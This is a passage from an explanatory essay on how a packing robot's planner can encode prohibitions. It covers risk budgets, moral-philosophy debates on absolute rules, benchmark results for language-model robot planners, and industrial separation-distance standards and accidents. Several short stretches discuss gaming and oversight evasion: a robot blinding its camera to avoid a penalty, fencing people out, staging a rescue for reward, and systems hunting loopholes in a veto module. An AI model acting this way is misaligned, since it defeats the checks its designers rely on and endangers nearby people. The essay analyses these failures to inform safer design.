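The sum can greatly overstate the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a person is resting a hand in the arm's path, and the arm spends 20 steps there. The 1% risks at each step add up to 20%, but the true risk is still 1% because the same hand accounts for all of them. According to *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023), overestimates like this can leave the planner without any acceptable path, and the robot freezes again. An equal split worsens the problem as obstacles are added, because it divides the limit by the number of obstacles times the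 number of time steps (*CC-VPSTO*, 2024). With three people and 20 steps, a limit of 2% becomes about 0.03% for each combination of person and step. The alternative is to estimate the risk of the whole path directly, which takes more computation.

Even a correct limit on each plan's risk doesn't limit how much risk accumulates over many plans. A robot with a 2% risk of touching someone per box has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 50 boxes. The probabilities alone don't determine whether the limit should cover a lift, a box, a working day or the robot's whole life, so the designer has to decide.

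A finite penalty avoids the problem. If each contact subtracts 50 points, a lift with a 1% risk of contact loses 0.5 points on average, and five such lifts lose 2.5. The robot reaches the same decision whether it scores the lifts one at a time or together.

### The same problem in moral philosophy

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raised the same difficulty for moral theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. Tarsney retells its example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people, and shooting the skier is the only way to prevent it. The moral theory in the example permits killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who is a threat by accident, and nobody can tell which kind of threat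 each skier is.

Suppose the theory tolerates a risk of up to 10%, and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. The theory then permits shooting either one alone, but forbids shooting both because that carries a 17% risk of killing an innocent person.

Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that every absolute rule has three options for handling risk, all of them bad. If it forbids any risk of violation, it forbids nearly everything, as an infinite penalty does. If it forbids only actions that are sure to violate it, it almost never applies. If it sets a probability threshold in between, it conflicts with the plausible principle that if A is acceptable whether or not one does B, and B is acceptable whether or not one does A, then doing both should be acceptable.

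One reply rejects the assumption that the two acts are independent. Huemer attributes to Hawley's *Moral absolutism defended* (2008) the view that shooting the second skier becomes wrong once one has shot the first, because the total risk would then be too high. Huemer objects that a court system convicts so many people that it would exceed any reasonable limit on total risk. If each juror had a personal limit instead, the standard of proof would depend on which trials the jurors had sat through before. This dependence on past acts is less strange for a robot, since risk allocation works the same way. A designer can give a robot a daily risk budget and accept that it becomes more cautious as the day goes on. The size of the budget is still arbitrary, and adding a second robot with the same budget doubles the total risk allowed.

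Another version of the threshold limits the risk to each individual, so that risks to different people don't add up. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier who can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant, or by bombing one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. A limit of 10% per person would forbid shooting the man but permit bombing a city, because each inhabitant's risk is exactly 10%. The same limit would permit a robot to take an action certain to hit one of 100 passers-by at random, since each would face a risk of only 1%.

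Tarsney replies by judging each choice separately and giving no independent verdict on combinations. Shooting both skiers is then permissible, even with one bullet, because it still carries out two choices. But if a single bullet through both were the only possible shot, there would be only one choice, and the rule would forbid it. Tarsney accepts this as a real drawback. He also describes an agent who takes 1,000 separate 1% risks of killing someone, each to save ten people, and is almost certain to kill at least one innocent person. A robot that repeats the same movement all day is in much the same position, so judging choices separately is a poor fit for machines.

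In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that the problem comes from fixed limits on the risk of each individual act, and that some other absolute rules avoid it. One is the lexicographic order, but it lets any reduction in risk outweigh any benefit. Another caps the total benefit below the value of keeping the rule. The packing task already has such a cap because the box holds ten items. With P = 100, the robot never knowingly breaks the rule, and it never accepts more than a 10% risk of breaking it for anything it could gain. Lee-Stronach has to explain why helping each additional person should count for less, but in the packing task the cap comes from the size of the box. The approach fails for tasks without a cap, such as the endless conveyor belt. Huemer prefers to abandon absolute rules and weigh each reason by its probability, which amounts to using a finite penalty.

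### Barrington's case for absolute constraints

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, defends absolute constraints as a safety measure for advanced AI systems, whether or not absolutism is the correct moral theory. His main argument runs as follows:

1. For some acts, such as killing millions of people, designers are almost certain that they do not want the system to perform them.
2. They are much less certain that the system is aligned, meaning that it behaves as they want.
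3. If the system sets out to perform such an act, either the designers want the act after all or the system is misaligned.
4. Misalignment was much more probable to begin with, so it is the more probable explanation.
5. A well-worded prohibition on the act should therefore improve the system's behaviour.

Suppose designers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of misalignment of this kind and a one-in-a-million chance that they would want the act. If the system then tries to perform the act, it is misaligned with a probability of about 99.9%. Similarly, if the packing robot's highest-scoring plan involves striking a hand to pack three more items, the score is probably wrong.

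These premises support a strong prohibition, which a large finite penalty could also provide. The argument for an absolute rule is that a mistaken score can be wrong by any amount, so it can outweigh any finite penalty but not a hard constraint.

Barrington gives three further arguments. First, a system that maximises wellbeing might replace humanity with beings who turn resources into happiness more efficiently. Designers could try to prevent this by making the system believe that humans are worth more, but it might discover that the belief is false or draw other harmful conclusions from it. A duty not to kill doesn't require a false belief. Second, absolute constraints could make a system easier to correct, since a system that prefers to keep running could still have a duty not to interfere with its off switch. Third, systems that learn by trial and error have to try actions that may turn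 out badly, and a prohibition keeps them from trying the catastrophic ones, with little loss because those are hardly ever the best actions.

To handle risk, Barrington modifies the lexicographic order. The system calculates the expected weight of the duties an act would violate and rounds it to the nearest multiple of a number n. Expected value then decides between acts with the same rounded weight. Suppose contact with a person counts as −1 and n is 0.03. Standing still and slow packing have expected weights of −0.0009 and −0.001, which both round to zero, while fast packing has −0.02, which rounds to −0.03. The robot therefore rejects fast packing and chooses slow packing over standing still because it gets seven items into the box.

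Rounding the expected weight takes severity into account. A simpler rule, which *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) calls discounting, ignores every sufficiently small probability, so it would treat a tiny risk of killing one person the same as an equal risk of killing a billion. With rounding, a contact that counts as −100 has an expected weight of −0.1 at a risk of 0.1%, which is far too much to round to zero.

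The method also helps when every option is too risky. If two plans have a 10.0% and a 10.1% risk of contact, both round to −0.09, and the robot can choose the one that packs more. If the risks are 10.4% and 10.6%, they round to −0.09 and −0.12, so the robot chooses the lower-risk plan however much less it packs. Any rule that tolerates small risks but never lets other benefits outweigh large ones must have some jump of this kind.

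Jackson and Smith's problem arises here in another form. Five lifts with a 1% risk each round to zero when weighed separately, but as a single plan they have a weight of −0.05, which rounds to −0.06. Barrington suggests rounding more finely after the system has taken some risk. This is similar to Hawley's reply, and Huemer's objection about the jurors applies to it as well.

Barrington acknowledges another oddity in rounding small risks to zero. Ronnie aims a revolver with 100 chambers, one of them loaded, at Amber. If the loaded chamber is in line, firing kills her, and not firing lets many other people die. If an empty one is in line, firing only frightens her, and not firing does no harm. The 1% risk of killing Amber is small enough to round to zero, so Ronnie should fire to protect the others. Yet if he knew that the loaded chamber was in line, his duty would forbid firing, and if he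 knew that it wasn't, he would have no reason to fire. He should therefore fire only while he doesn't know whether the loaded chamber is in line. This violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if an act is right whatever the answer to a question, it is also right when the answer is unknown.

Barrington considers the violation reasonable for an absolutist. Critics might expect an advanced system to drop such a rule once it learned that following the rule reduced its reward. Barrington replies that training can penalise the risk itself, for instance by punishing a medical system for prescribing a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient survives. Another design has one module that proposes actions and another that vetoes those with unacceptable risks, so the proposing module learns that forbidden proposals receive no reward. It would also learn which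 harmful proposals pass the veto, and Barrington concedes that a system would have an incentive to look for loopholes in its duties.

### When no plan avoids the violation

Sometimes a robot is already in a situation where every course of action leads to a violation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, call such states dead ends and give the example of a car that is too close to an obstacle to brake in time. A planner should avoid these states, which lie outside the viability kernel. To recognise them, it has to determine whether even the best possible emergency manoeuvre would fail to prevent a violation. If a robot that is still learning to drive judges by its own performance instead, it may treat all narrow roads as dangerous because it has run off a few.

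*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) addresses planning when dead ends, states from which the goal is unreachable, may be unavoidable. The planner looks for the lowest-cost way to a goal. The obvious approach is to assign a finite penalty D for entering a dead end and stop there.

This can produce an absurd ranking. Imagine a state with a single action, which reaches the goal with probability ε, leads to a dead end otherwise, and costs ε(D + 1). The expected cost of being in that state is

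ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

With D = 100 and ε = 1%, this comes to 100.01, while the penalty for the dead end itself is 100. The planner therefore prefers a state where the goal is impossible to one with a 1% chance of reaching it.

Kolobov and colleagues point out that raising D does not help, because the state always costs ε more than the dead end. This is true only because the action's cost grows with D. If the action always cost 1.01, any D above 101 would make the state cost less than the dead end. The example therefore proves that no single penalty is high enough for every problem, though a high enough penalty exists for each problem with fixed costs.

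Their solution for the finite case lets the robot give up. Whenever the expected cost of reaching the goal is D or more, the robot incurs a penalty of D and stops, so no state has a higher expected cost than a dead end. This is equivalent to adding to every state an action that incurs D and ends the task, which lets standard planning algorithms solve the problem. The approach suits a case like their concert-goer, who would lose only the price of a ticket by missing the show, but it suits physical harm less well, because a robot whose arm is swinging towards a hand can't end the episode by accepting a penalty.

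If dead ends have infinite cost, every policy that might reach one has an infinite expected cost. Kolobov and colleagues compare this to climbing Mount Everest, where every route carries a risk of death. They replace the single cost with two criteria in lexicographic order. The planner first finds the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then picks the one among them with the lowest expected cost over successful runs.

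They also prove that each problem has a finite threshold above which a penalty D leads to the same policies as these two criteria. In their example, one action costs 1 and has an even chance of reaching the goal or a dead end, and another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. At D = 4 both have an expected cost of 3, so a planner could choose either. With a higher D it chooses the safe action, and with a lower D the risky one. On 21 benchmark problems, D = 500 was always high enough, and solving the finite-penalty version was at least ten times faster. They know of no principled way to find the threshold in advance, although a good guess is usually easy.

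The two criteria cannot rank policies inside a dead end, because all policies there have the same value. Suppose the goal is to finish packing without touching anyone, and contact has become unavoidable. The criteria then rate braking hard the same as hitting a person's hand at full speed.

### A knife already in the gripper

Suppose the packing robot mistook the knife for a spatula and realizes this while holding it. It could sweep the items into the box with the flat of the blade, which takes ten steps. It could carry the knife to a rack, which takes four steps, and then pack normally. Or it could open its gripper immediately and pack normally. All three plans fill the box, but the robot loses 0.1 points for each step it spends getting rid of the knife.

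| Plan | One-off penalty of 50 | Penalty of 50 per step | One-off 50, plus 1 per step and 50 for a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the knife and sweep | **−40** | −490 | −50 |
| Drop the knife at once | −40.1 | **−40.1** | −91.1 |
| Carry the knife to the rack | −40.4 | −190.4 | **−44.4** |

Letting go of the knife can't undo a one-off penalty the robot has already incurred, so the robot finishes the job with the knife in its gripper. If the penalty applies at every time step, the robot lets go immediately, even if a person's hand is underneath.

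In the last column, the designer penalizes picking up a knife separately from holding one. The large one-off penalty discourages the robot from grasping a knife. The small penalty per step gives it a reason to put the knife away, and the penalty for dropping makes a careful transfer worthwhile. If the designer raised the penalty per step to 20, the robot would lose 60 points over three extra steps to the rack, so it would drop the knife again. A heavier penalty on the forbidden state can therefore make the robot's response to a mistake more dangerous.

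An absolute rule does no better here, because every plan starts with the knife in the gripper. An infinite penalty gives every plan a utility of −∞, and a hard constraint rules them all out. If the robot then stands still by default, it keeps holding the knife. Weld and Etzioni's constraint covers only new violations, so it allows all three plans but gives no reason to prefer the rack.

### Choosing the least bad violation

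A planner that has to break a rule needs some measure of how badly each plan breaks it. Trevisan and colleagues' controller favours paths with a lower collision probability and fewer steps above its collision limit. If the robot starts above the limit, the controller still returns a path, because exceeding the limit adds a penalty without ruling the path out. The controller also always includes a path on which the robot brakes to a standstill, in case all the others are bad.

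The main objective of minimum-violation planning is to break the rules as little as possible. Jana Tumova and colleagues designed a version in 2013 for self-driving cars that cannot reach their destination without breaking a traffic rule. Their planner finds a route that breaks only the lowest-priority rules, for the shortest possible time. A car behind a broken-down van would cross into the other lane and return quickly, but it would not drive on the pavement.

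In the knife example, the planner would drop the knife at once, because that is the shortest violation. It carries the knife to the rack only if a higher-priority rule forbids dropping sharp objects near people. The method also requires the planner to reach the goal. If the goal were to pack all ten items and a knife lay on them, the planner would pick up the knife and hold it as briefly as it could, even though it could have packed seven items without breaking any rule. A designer who wants the prohibition to take priority over the task has to make the goal optional.

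Rulebooks, which Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed for self-driving cars in 2019, are more flexible on this point. Each rule has a measure of how badly a path breaks it, such as the speed of a collision or the time spent in the wrong lane, and the designer ranks the rules. Reaching the goal can be a rule ranked below the prohibitions. For the packing robot, the order might be to avoid injuring anyone, then to keep weapons out of the gripper, then to pack. The robot would then leave the knife on the pile, but if it were already holding the knife above the person's hand, it would carry the knife to the rack.

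A designer can also leave two rules unranked when there is no good reason to put either first. If one plan is then better on the first rule and worse on the second, the rulebook does not determine which to choose, and the designer needs a further rule or a person to decide. Ranked rules have the usual weakness of a lexicographic order, in that the robot will hardly ever use the rule about packing to choose a plan unless the designer treats nearly equal injury risks as equal.

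## Defining the forbidden object and the human in the workspace

So far, the designer of the packing robot has started with a forbidden set F. To get F from a rule like "no weapon in the gripper", the designer must define what counts as a weapon and when one is in the gripper. The rule about people raises a different problem, because someone can walk into the work area whatever the robot does. The designer must choose between penalising the person's presence and penalising how the robot behaves while the person is there.

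### What counts as a weapon

A designer can define a weapon by the kind of object it is, by how the robot uses it, or by what somebody intends to do with it. These three definitions give different results for ordinary household objects.

| Object | Kind: it is on a list of weapons | Use: the robot moves it in a way that could injure someone | Intention: someone wants to hurt or threaten with it |
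|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife | Forbidden if the list includes knives, even for slicing bread | Forbidden close to a hand, allowed on an empty chopping board | Allowed for cooking |
| Scissors | Depends on how long the list is | Forbidden if carried points first towards a person | Allowed for opening a parcel |
| Heavy pan | Allowed | Forbidden if swung at head height beside someone | Forbidden if the user wants to hit someone |
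| Toy gun | Allowed, if the camera can tell it from a real one | Allowed, since it can hardly injure anyone | Forbidden if the user wants to frighten a shopkeeper |

The list is the easiest definition to check because whether an object is a knife doesn't change during the task, and the robot can often tell from one camera image. But the list stops the robot from slicing bread with a knife while still letting it swing a pan at someone's head. It also makes the packing robot leave three items behind even when the nearest person is in another building.

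Defining a weapon by its use avoids both mistakes, but the planner then has to predict injuries. In practice, the weapon rule becomes an extension of the rule against touching people. The designer counts contact by anything in the gripper as contact by the robot and requires the robot to keep sharp or heavy objects farther from people.

Intention is the hardest to apply. In plan B, the robot lifts the knife to reach three items, so a definition based on the robot's own purpose would permit the plan. The purpose that matters is usually the user's, which the robot can infer only from the user's words and behaviour. Someone who plans to stab a neighbour can ask for the knife in the same words as someone who wants to chop onions.

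In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) explain why such words are difficult for robotics. Traditional physical safety means staying out of an unsafe subset of physical states, which is a forbidden set as defined here. Semantic safety, by contrast, depends on what objects mean to people. For example, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old is dangerous, but the positions of the robot, the berry and the child don't show this. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every such rule. They also see no sharp line between physical and semantic safety. The word "weapon" involves both, since a blade's sharpness is physical but its role in a threat is not.

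A workable compromise combines a list with facts the robot can measure. For example, the designer might forbid holding an unsheathed blade while a person is within a metre. The packing robot would then move the knife and pack all ten items when it is alone, and pack seven when someone is standing at the table. But if a person walked up while the robot was holding the knife, the robot would be breaking the rule without doing anything new.

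### When the gripper has it

The planner's model represents what the gripper holds as a variable with a definite value. A real robot infers this from the position of its fingers, the force on them and the camera image, and the designer still has to choose which arrangements count as holding an object.

Suppose "holding" means that the fingers have closed around the object and lifted it. Then a robot that pushes the knife across the table with closed fingers isn't holding it, and one that lifts a tray with the knife on it is holding only the tray. Under a wider definition, the robot holds an object whenever moving the gripper moves the object. This would cover the pushed knife and the knife on the tray, but also any knives in a cutlery drawer, so the robot could no longer open the drawer to fetch a spoon.

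The right definition depends on the reason for the rule. If the designer is worried about cuts, a knife that slides along the table towards a hand is as bad as one in the fingers, while a knife in a closed box is harmless. If the designer is worried that the robot might deliver a weapon to someone, the closed box matters most. A planner may also exploit whatever the definition leaves out.

### Tasks where a knife is acceptable

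*ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 23 simulated tasks for robot arms whose planner is a language model that can interpret images. Ten tasks are safe if the planner first deals with a hazard, eight have no hazard, and five have a goal that the planner should refuse. A knife appears in eight of the 23 tasks.

| Task with a knife | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
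| Cut a banana; put the knife in a block | Do it |
| The same two tasks with a person's hand nearby | Ask for help so that the hand is out of the way, then do it |
| Cut a cable; cut a battery; damage a laptop; stab a hand | Refuse |

A ban on holding knives would block four acceptable tasks, including two with no hazard. A better definition of "weapon" would not help either, because the benchmark treats cutting the cable as dangerous due to possible sparks, and few people would call a knife cutting a cable a weapon. The definition of the forbidden set has to specify what the knife is about to cut and who is near it.

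The benchmark's safety test uses distances and regions. In the banana task, it checks where the knife, the fruit and the hand are and returns either safe or unsafe, so it has the form of a step function. The test uses exact positions from the simulator, which a real robot wouldn't have. Zhang and colleagues also judge each run by its last safety label, so a run in which the knife passed close to the hand but ended up clear of it could still count as safe.

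They tested five models released in 2024, all now several generations old, with 100 runs per task and objects in random positions. These are the results of three models on cutting a banana near a hand:

| Model | Recognised the danger to a person | Asked for help | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88 | 80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 100 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o mini and Qwen2-VL 72B identified the hazard every time and cut the banana anyway. These planners did not score their plans against a penalty, so identifying a hazard did not have to change the action they chose. When the researchers removed the option of asking for help, none of the five models finished either hazardous knife task in a safe state, and GPT-4o still completed the tasks in 94% of runs.

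On four tasks with avoidable hazards, an explicit warning to be careful raised GPT-4o's share of safe endings from 66% to 73% but lowered its share of runs that were both safe and complete from 59% to 21%. On the five tasks that the planner should refuse, 83% of GPT-4o's runs ended safely, compared with 41% for Qwen2-VL 72B and 100% for the smaller Qwen2-VL 7B. The smaller model's perfect score may overstate how safely it plans. About a third of its runs across the whole benchmark contained commands in an invalid format, and a run also ends safely when the robot can't carry out a harmful command.

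Zhang and colleagues also give each run a cost, and their values show how easily a designer can set a penalty too low. An ordinary action adds 100, a request for help adds 10,000, and an unsafe or incomplete ending adds 10,000. A robot that asks for help once and then cuts the banana in two actions has a total cost of 10,200, the same as a robot that cuts it next to the hand without asking. A robot that does nothing has a lower total of 10,000. When help became available, GPT-4o's average cost on the two hazardous knife tasks rose from 10,200 to 10,750, although its rate of safe completion rose from zero to 88%.

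The researchers used this cost only to compare models. A planner that minimised it would do nothing. If the cost were 30,000 for an unsafe run and 20,000 for a safe but incomplete one, asking for help would be the lowest-cost way to deal with the banana, and refusing would have a lower cost than cutting the cable.

### Grading how the robot carries the knife

A designer can score how the robot carries the knife instead of forbidding it. In *PlanIt*, Jain, Das and colleagues (2014) learned such scores from volunteers on the internet, who watched short videos of a simulated robot and marked parts of each as good, bad or neutral. They didn't have to give reasons. An algorithm then fitted the curves for distance and angle that best predicted the bad parts.

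Most of the videos were about moving through bedrooms and living rooms without, for example, blocking someone's view of the television. Jain and colleagues also applied the method to a robot arm carrying a knife near people and other objects. The learned costs were high when the blade pointed at a person, and highest near the face. The researchers presented this result as a map and measured accuracy only for navigation. In living rooms, the model was wrong 17% of the time about which of two paths people preferred, compared with 23% for rules written by experts.

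For the packing robot, suppose that carrying the knife past a person lowers a plan's score by 0.5 if the blade points away from them and by 4 if it points at them. Plan B then scores 9.5 or 6, while plan A still scores 7. The robot moves the knife if it can keep the blade turned away and otherwise leaves it where it is. A ban would make the robot pack seven items in both cases.

The weakness of a graded cost is that enough task benefit can outweigh it. If the knife lay on six items, the planner would accept pointing the blade at someone to move it. Volunteers watching a video also judge how a movement looks, which may differ from how likely it is to injure anyone. A designer can use both shapes, with graded costs for ordinary carrying and a large step for a bare blade within, say, 30 cm of a face.

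### Penalising a person's presence

"No human in the workspace" is a different sort of rule from "no weapon in the gripper", because the robot controls its gripper but not people. A state prohibition penalises a situation however it arose, while an act prohibition penalises what the robot itself does in that situation.

Suppose a person is standing in the work area and will stay there whatever the robot does. The table compares a penalty of 50 for the person's presence with a penalty of 50 for the robot moving while the person is inside. Each penalty applies once, and the best plan under each rule is in bold.

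| Plan | No rule | Presence penalised | Movement penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast packing | **10** | **−40** | −40 |
| Slow packing | 7 | −43 | −43 |
| Standing still | 0 | −50 | **0** |

The presence penalty lowers every plan's utility by the same amount, so the robot keeps working beside the person as if there were no rule. A larger penalty makes no difference, and an infinite one leaves every plan tied at −∞.

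Applying the presence penalty at every step can make the problem worse by giving the robot a strong reason to hurry, even though the penalty is meant to protect the person. If fast packing takes 5 steps, slow packing takes 20, and the run ends when the box is full, the robot loses 250 points by working fast and 1,000 by working slowly.

The fault is different if the robot can influence whether people are present. Suppose someone reaches in during 40% of boxes, so the presence penalty averages 20 points per box. A robot that can close a gate avoids almost all of that penalty by shutting people out. Closing the gate is sometimes right, and many factories fence off their robots, but it is wrong if the person needs to reach an emergency switch or the gate locks somebody else in. A robot without a gate might keep people away by swinging its arm at them, unless another rule forbids that.

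The robot can also gain by failing to detect people. If the penalty depends on a camera alarm, the robot can avoid it by turning the camera to the wall while a person is still in the work area. It is better to base the penalty on the estimated probability that someone is there, because looking away does not make the area more likely to be empty.

"Do not move while a person is inside" avoids the problem of the constant penalty because the robot can always satisfy the rule by standing still, which is a better option than carrying on. The rule also reduces the incentive to exclude people but doesn't remove it. A robot that has to stop for a whole box loses the 10 points it could have earned, so a gate is worth at most 4 points per box on average instead of 20. The designer can deal with the camera problem by letting the robot move only when its sensors have confirmed that the area is clear,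 so that a robot with a blocked camera can't work at all.

The act prohibition also needs a rule for when the robot may restart. Queensland's Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor describes an accident in January 2025 in which an industrial arm at a food packaging company reactivated, knocked a worker over and pressed down on them, breaking three ribs. The robot therefore has to stop when someone enters and stay still until that person has left.

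It also needs an exception, because an arm that has pinned someone's hand must move to release it. The exception should be narrow. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a self-driving taxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its software had misclassified the situation, and the planner pulled over when it should have stayed still.

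### Constraints on one's own acts

Moral philosophers make a similar distinction. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick contrasted the goal of minimising violations of people's rights with what he called side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuing any goal. His example is an angry mob that will kill and burn unless someone punishes a man for a crime he did not commit. Punishing him may be right if the aim is to minimise violations, but it is wrong under a side constraint, even though more people will suffer.

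Suppose a machine next to the packing robot is about to crush two people's hands. The robot can press the machine's stop button, but only by injuring a third person's hand with its arm. If each injured hand subtracts 50 points, pressing the button scores −50 and standing still scores −100, so the robot injures the third person. If the penalty covers only injuries the robot inflicts, standing still scores zero, so the robot does not move.

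Even that penalty falls short of a side constraint, because it makes the robot minimise its own violations over time. The robot would strike one hand now if this saved it from striking two later, whereas a hard constraint that checks each action separately would block the first strike too. In decision-theoretic terms, a step-function utility therefore always expresses a goal, and penalising acts instead of states changes only what that goal is about.

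Nozick asked whether it is irrational to refuse one violation that would prevent several. He answered that people are ends in themselves, and others may not use them as mere means without their consent. Designers have a more practical reason to prefer constraints. The robot's prediction about the other machine may be wrong, while the blow to the third person is certain. However, a robot under an act prohibition has no reason to help. It would stay still while a hand slid into the other machine, even if pressing the button put nobody at risk.

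Rewarding the robot for helping recreates the problem in Yun and colleagues' lake example, in which a robot nanny gains 0.3 by pushing a child into the water and then rescuing them. To remove this incentive, Yun and colleagues tested three ways of scoring a whole sequence of events. In the table, the child is already in the water at the start. The blame scores average the bad states after the first, and the last column reduces the blame when the same state occurs again.

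| What the robot does | Average utility | Blame | Blame, reduced for repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues the child | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues the child, pushes it in, rescues it again | 0.15 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Goes home | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

With the average, repeating the cycle scores the same as a single rescue, so nothing deters the robot from doing it again. Both blame scores penalize the extra push, but they also give a rescue the same score as doing nothing, so the robot has no reason to get the child out. Another drawback of reducing the blame for repeats is that each new push counts for less than the one before.

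A simpler fix is to make the reward for ending a danger no larger than the loss for creating it. If a child in the water counts as −0.2 and a rescue as 0.2, pushing the child in and pulling it out gains nothing, while a child who fell in by accident is still worth rescuing. The packing robot needs the same limit, because if the designer gave it a bonus each time it stopped for a hand, it could earn more by placing items where people have to reach in for them.

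### Protective stops and separation distance

Industrial safety rules mostly prohibit acts. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Its second part (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for complete installations, including protective stops, which a safety device triggers when someone comes too close, and monitored standstill, in which the robot stays powered while a safety system checks that it is not moving. It also sets requirements for restarting and for preventing people from becoming trapped inside a safeguarded area.

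The new edition includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for people and robots working together. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2011 edition had not addressed such work, and that the specification addressed it by setting limits on force, pressure and speed. The 2025 text does not use the term "collaborative robot". According to ISO, only an application can be collaborative, because the risk depends on what the robot is doing and carrying. The 2025 introduction contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. The same reasoning applies to the kitchen knife, whose danger depends on the task and the people nearby.

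One way to work near people is speed and separation monitoring. The robot may move while the gap between it and the nearest person is larger than a separation distance S, and it must slow down or stop before the gap becomes smaller. The distance has to cover everything that happens between the moment a person approaches and the moment the robot is at rest. The formula in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) adds up the robot's movement, the person's movement and a margin for error:

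S = (v_r t_r + b) + v_h(t_r + t_s) + (C + z_r + z_s)

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, t_r is the time the system takes to react, and t_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. The robot travels a distance v_r t_r before it starts braking and a further distance b while it brakes. C is an allowance for how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, and z_r and z_s allow for errors in the measured positions of the robot and the person.

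The packing robot must avoid a reaching hand. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives 2 metres per second for a reaching hand and 1.6 for a walking person as the standard speeds for placing safety devices. Suppose the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at a constant rate to a stop in 0.3 seconds, and the last three terms total 0.15 metres. The second column repeats the calculation for an arm moving half as fast with the same brakes.

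| Part of the distance | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Hand approaches while the robot reacts and stops | 0.80 m | 0.50 m |
| Arm moves before braking | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Arm moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| Intrusion and measurement errors | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Separation distance S | 1.20 m | 0.74 m |

Two thirds of the distance at full speed comes from the hand's movement, so even a short delay adds a lot to it. If the camera took 0.3 seconds to report a hand instead of 0.1, S would rise from 1.20 to 1.80 metres. Stopping times therefore need measuring on the real machine, and ISO (2025) requires a procedure for this in the first part of the standard.

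The calculation also defines "in the workspace" more usefully than a line on the table would. A hand one metre away is too close when the arm moves at full speed but far enough away at half speed. The forbidden set therefore consists of combinations of distance and speed. The robot can always leave this set by slowing down early enough, so the rule doesn't become a constant that has no effect on the choice of plan.

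Installations differ in how they draw the boundary. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robots surrounded by two fixed fields that a laser scanner monitors. The robot's speed falls linearly as a person crosses the outer warning field, reaching zero at the edge of the inner protective field. If the inner field ended at 1.2 metres and the outer one at 2 metres, the robot would move at half speed when a person was 1.6 metres away. This combines a ramp with a step, like the warning zones that some planners use near a limit.

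*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* uses moving boundaries. The system surrounds each link of the robot arm with a sphere and recalculates the radius every 0.1 seconds, so the spheres grow when the robot speeds up and shrink when it slows down. Production took 11% longer than with no safety stops, but less time than with a conventional method that adjusted speed by distance.

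The formula is harder to apply to a humanoid robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that the robot's stopping time depends on its balance and where it is in its stride, and that the robot may be walking towards the person. The engineers could only use the worst stopping time they had measured and restrict where the robot walked and how fast it moved. They did not present the result as a certified distance.

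The standard does not cover household robots, service robots among the public, or police and military uses. It would cover the packing robot in a warehouse but not in a kitchen, where visitors may include children who know nothing about the robot.

### The accident in Goseong

All these distances depend on a sensor that detects people. On 7 November 2023, a robotics company worker in his forties was checking a robot's sensor at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The robot, which lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets, grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, killing him.

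The first reports described a recognition error, and the story spread in that form. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reported that police initially believed the sensor had misidentified the man as a box, and The Korea Times (2023) carried the same account from the Yonhap news agency.

A day later the police account had changed. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of investigations at the local police station said the robot was a simple machine that picks up boxes and has no advanced artificial intelligence. Another official, who was not named, said camera footage showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the robot. He denied that the robot had confused a human with a box. Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* added that the police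 thought human error was a more likely cause than a fault in the machine, although they were still investigating its design.

If the later account is right, the sensor worked as designed, because there was a box in front of it. But detecting a box was enough to start the arm, whether or not a person was holding it, so a more accurate box detector would not have saved the man. A separate test for people might have, as might a rule that treated anything unexpected within the robot's reach as a possible person. Laser scanners in factories follow the second approach and stop the robot for any object in their field, whether a trolley or a leg.

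People can also switch such protection off. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Company owner jailed and firm fined £700,000 after death of employee* reports on a British garden supplies firm where a robotic packing arm crushed a worker to death in 2017 as he tried to clean a sensor. The production line had come with fencing and a system that cut the power when anyone stepped inside. Within weeks of the line's installation in early 2015, someone had deliberately disabled or bypassed both.

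## What a planner does with an incomplete prohibition

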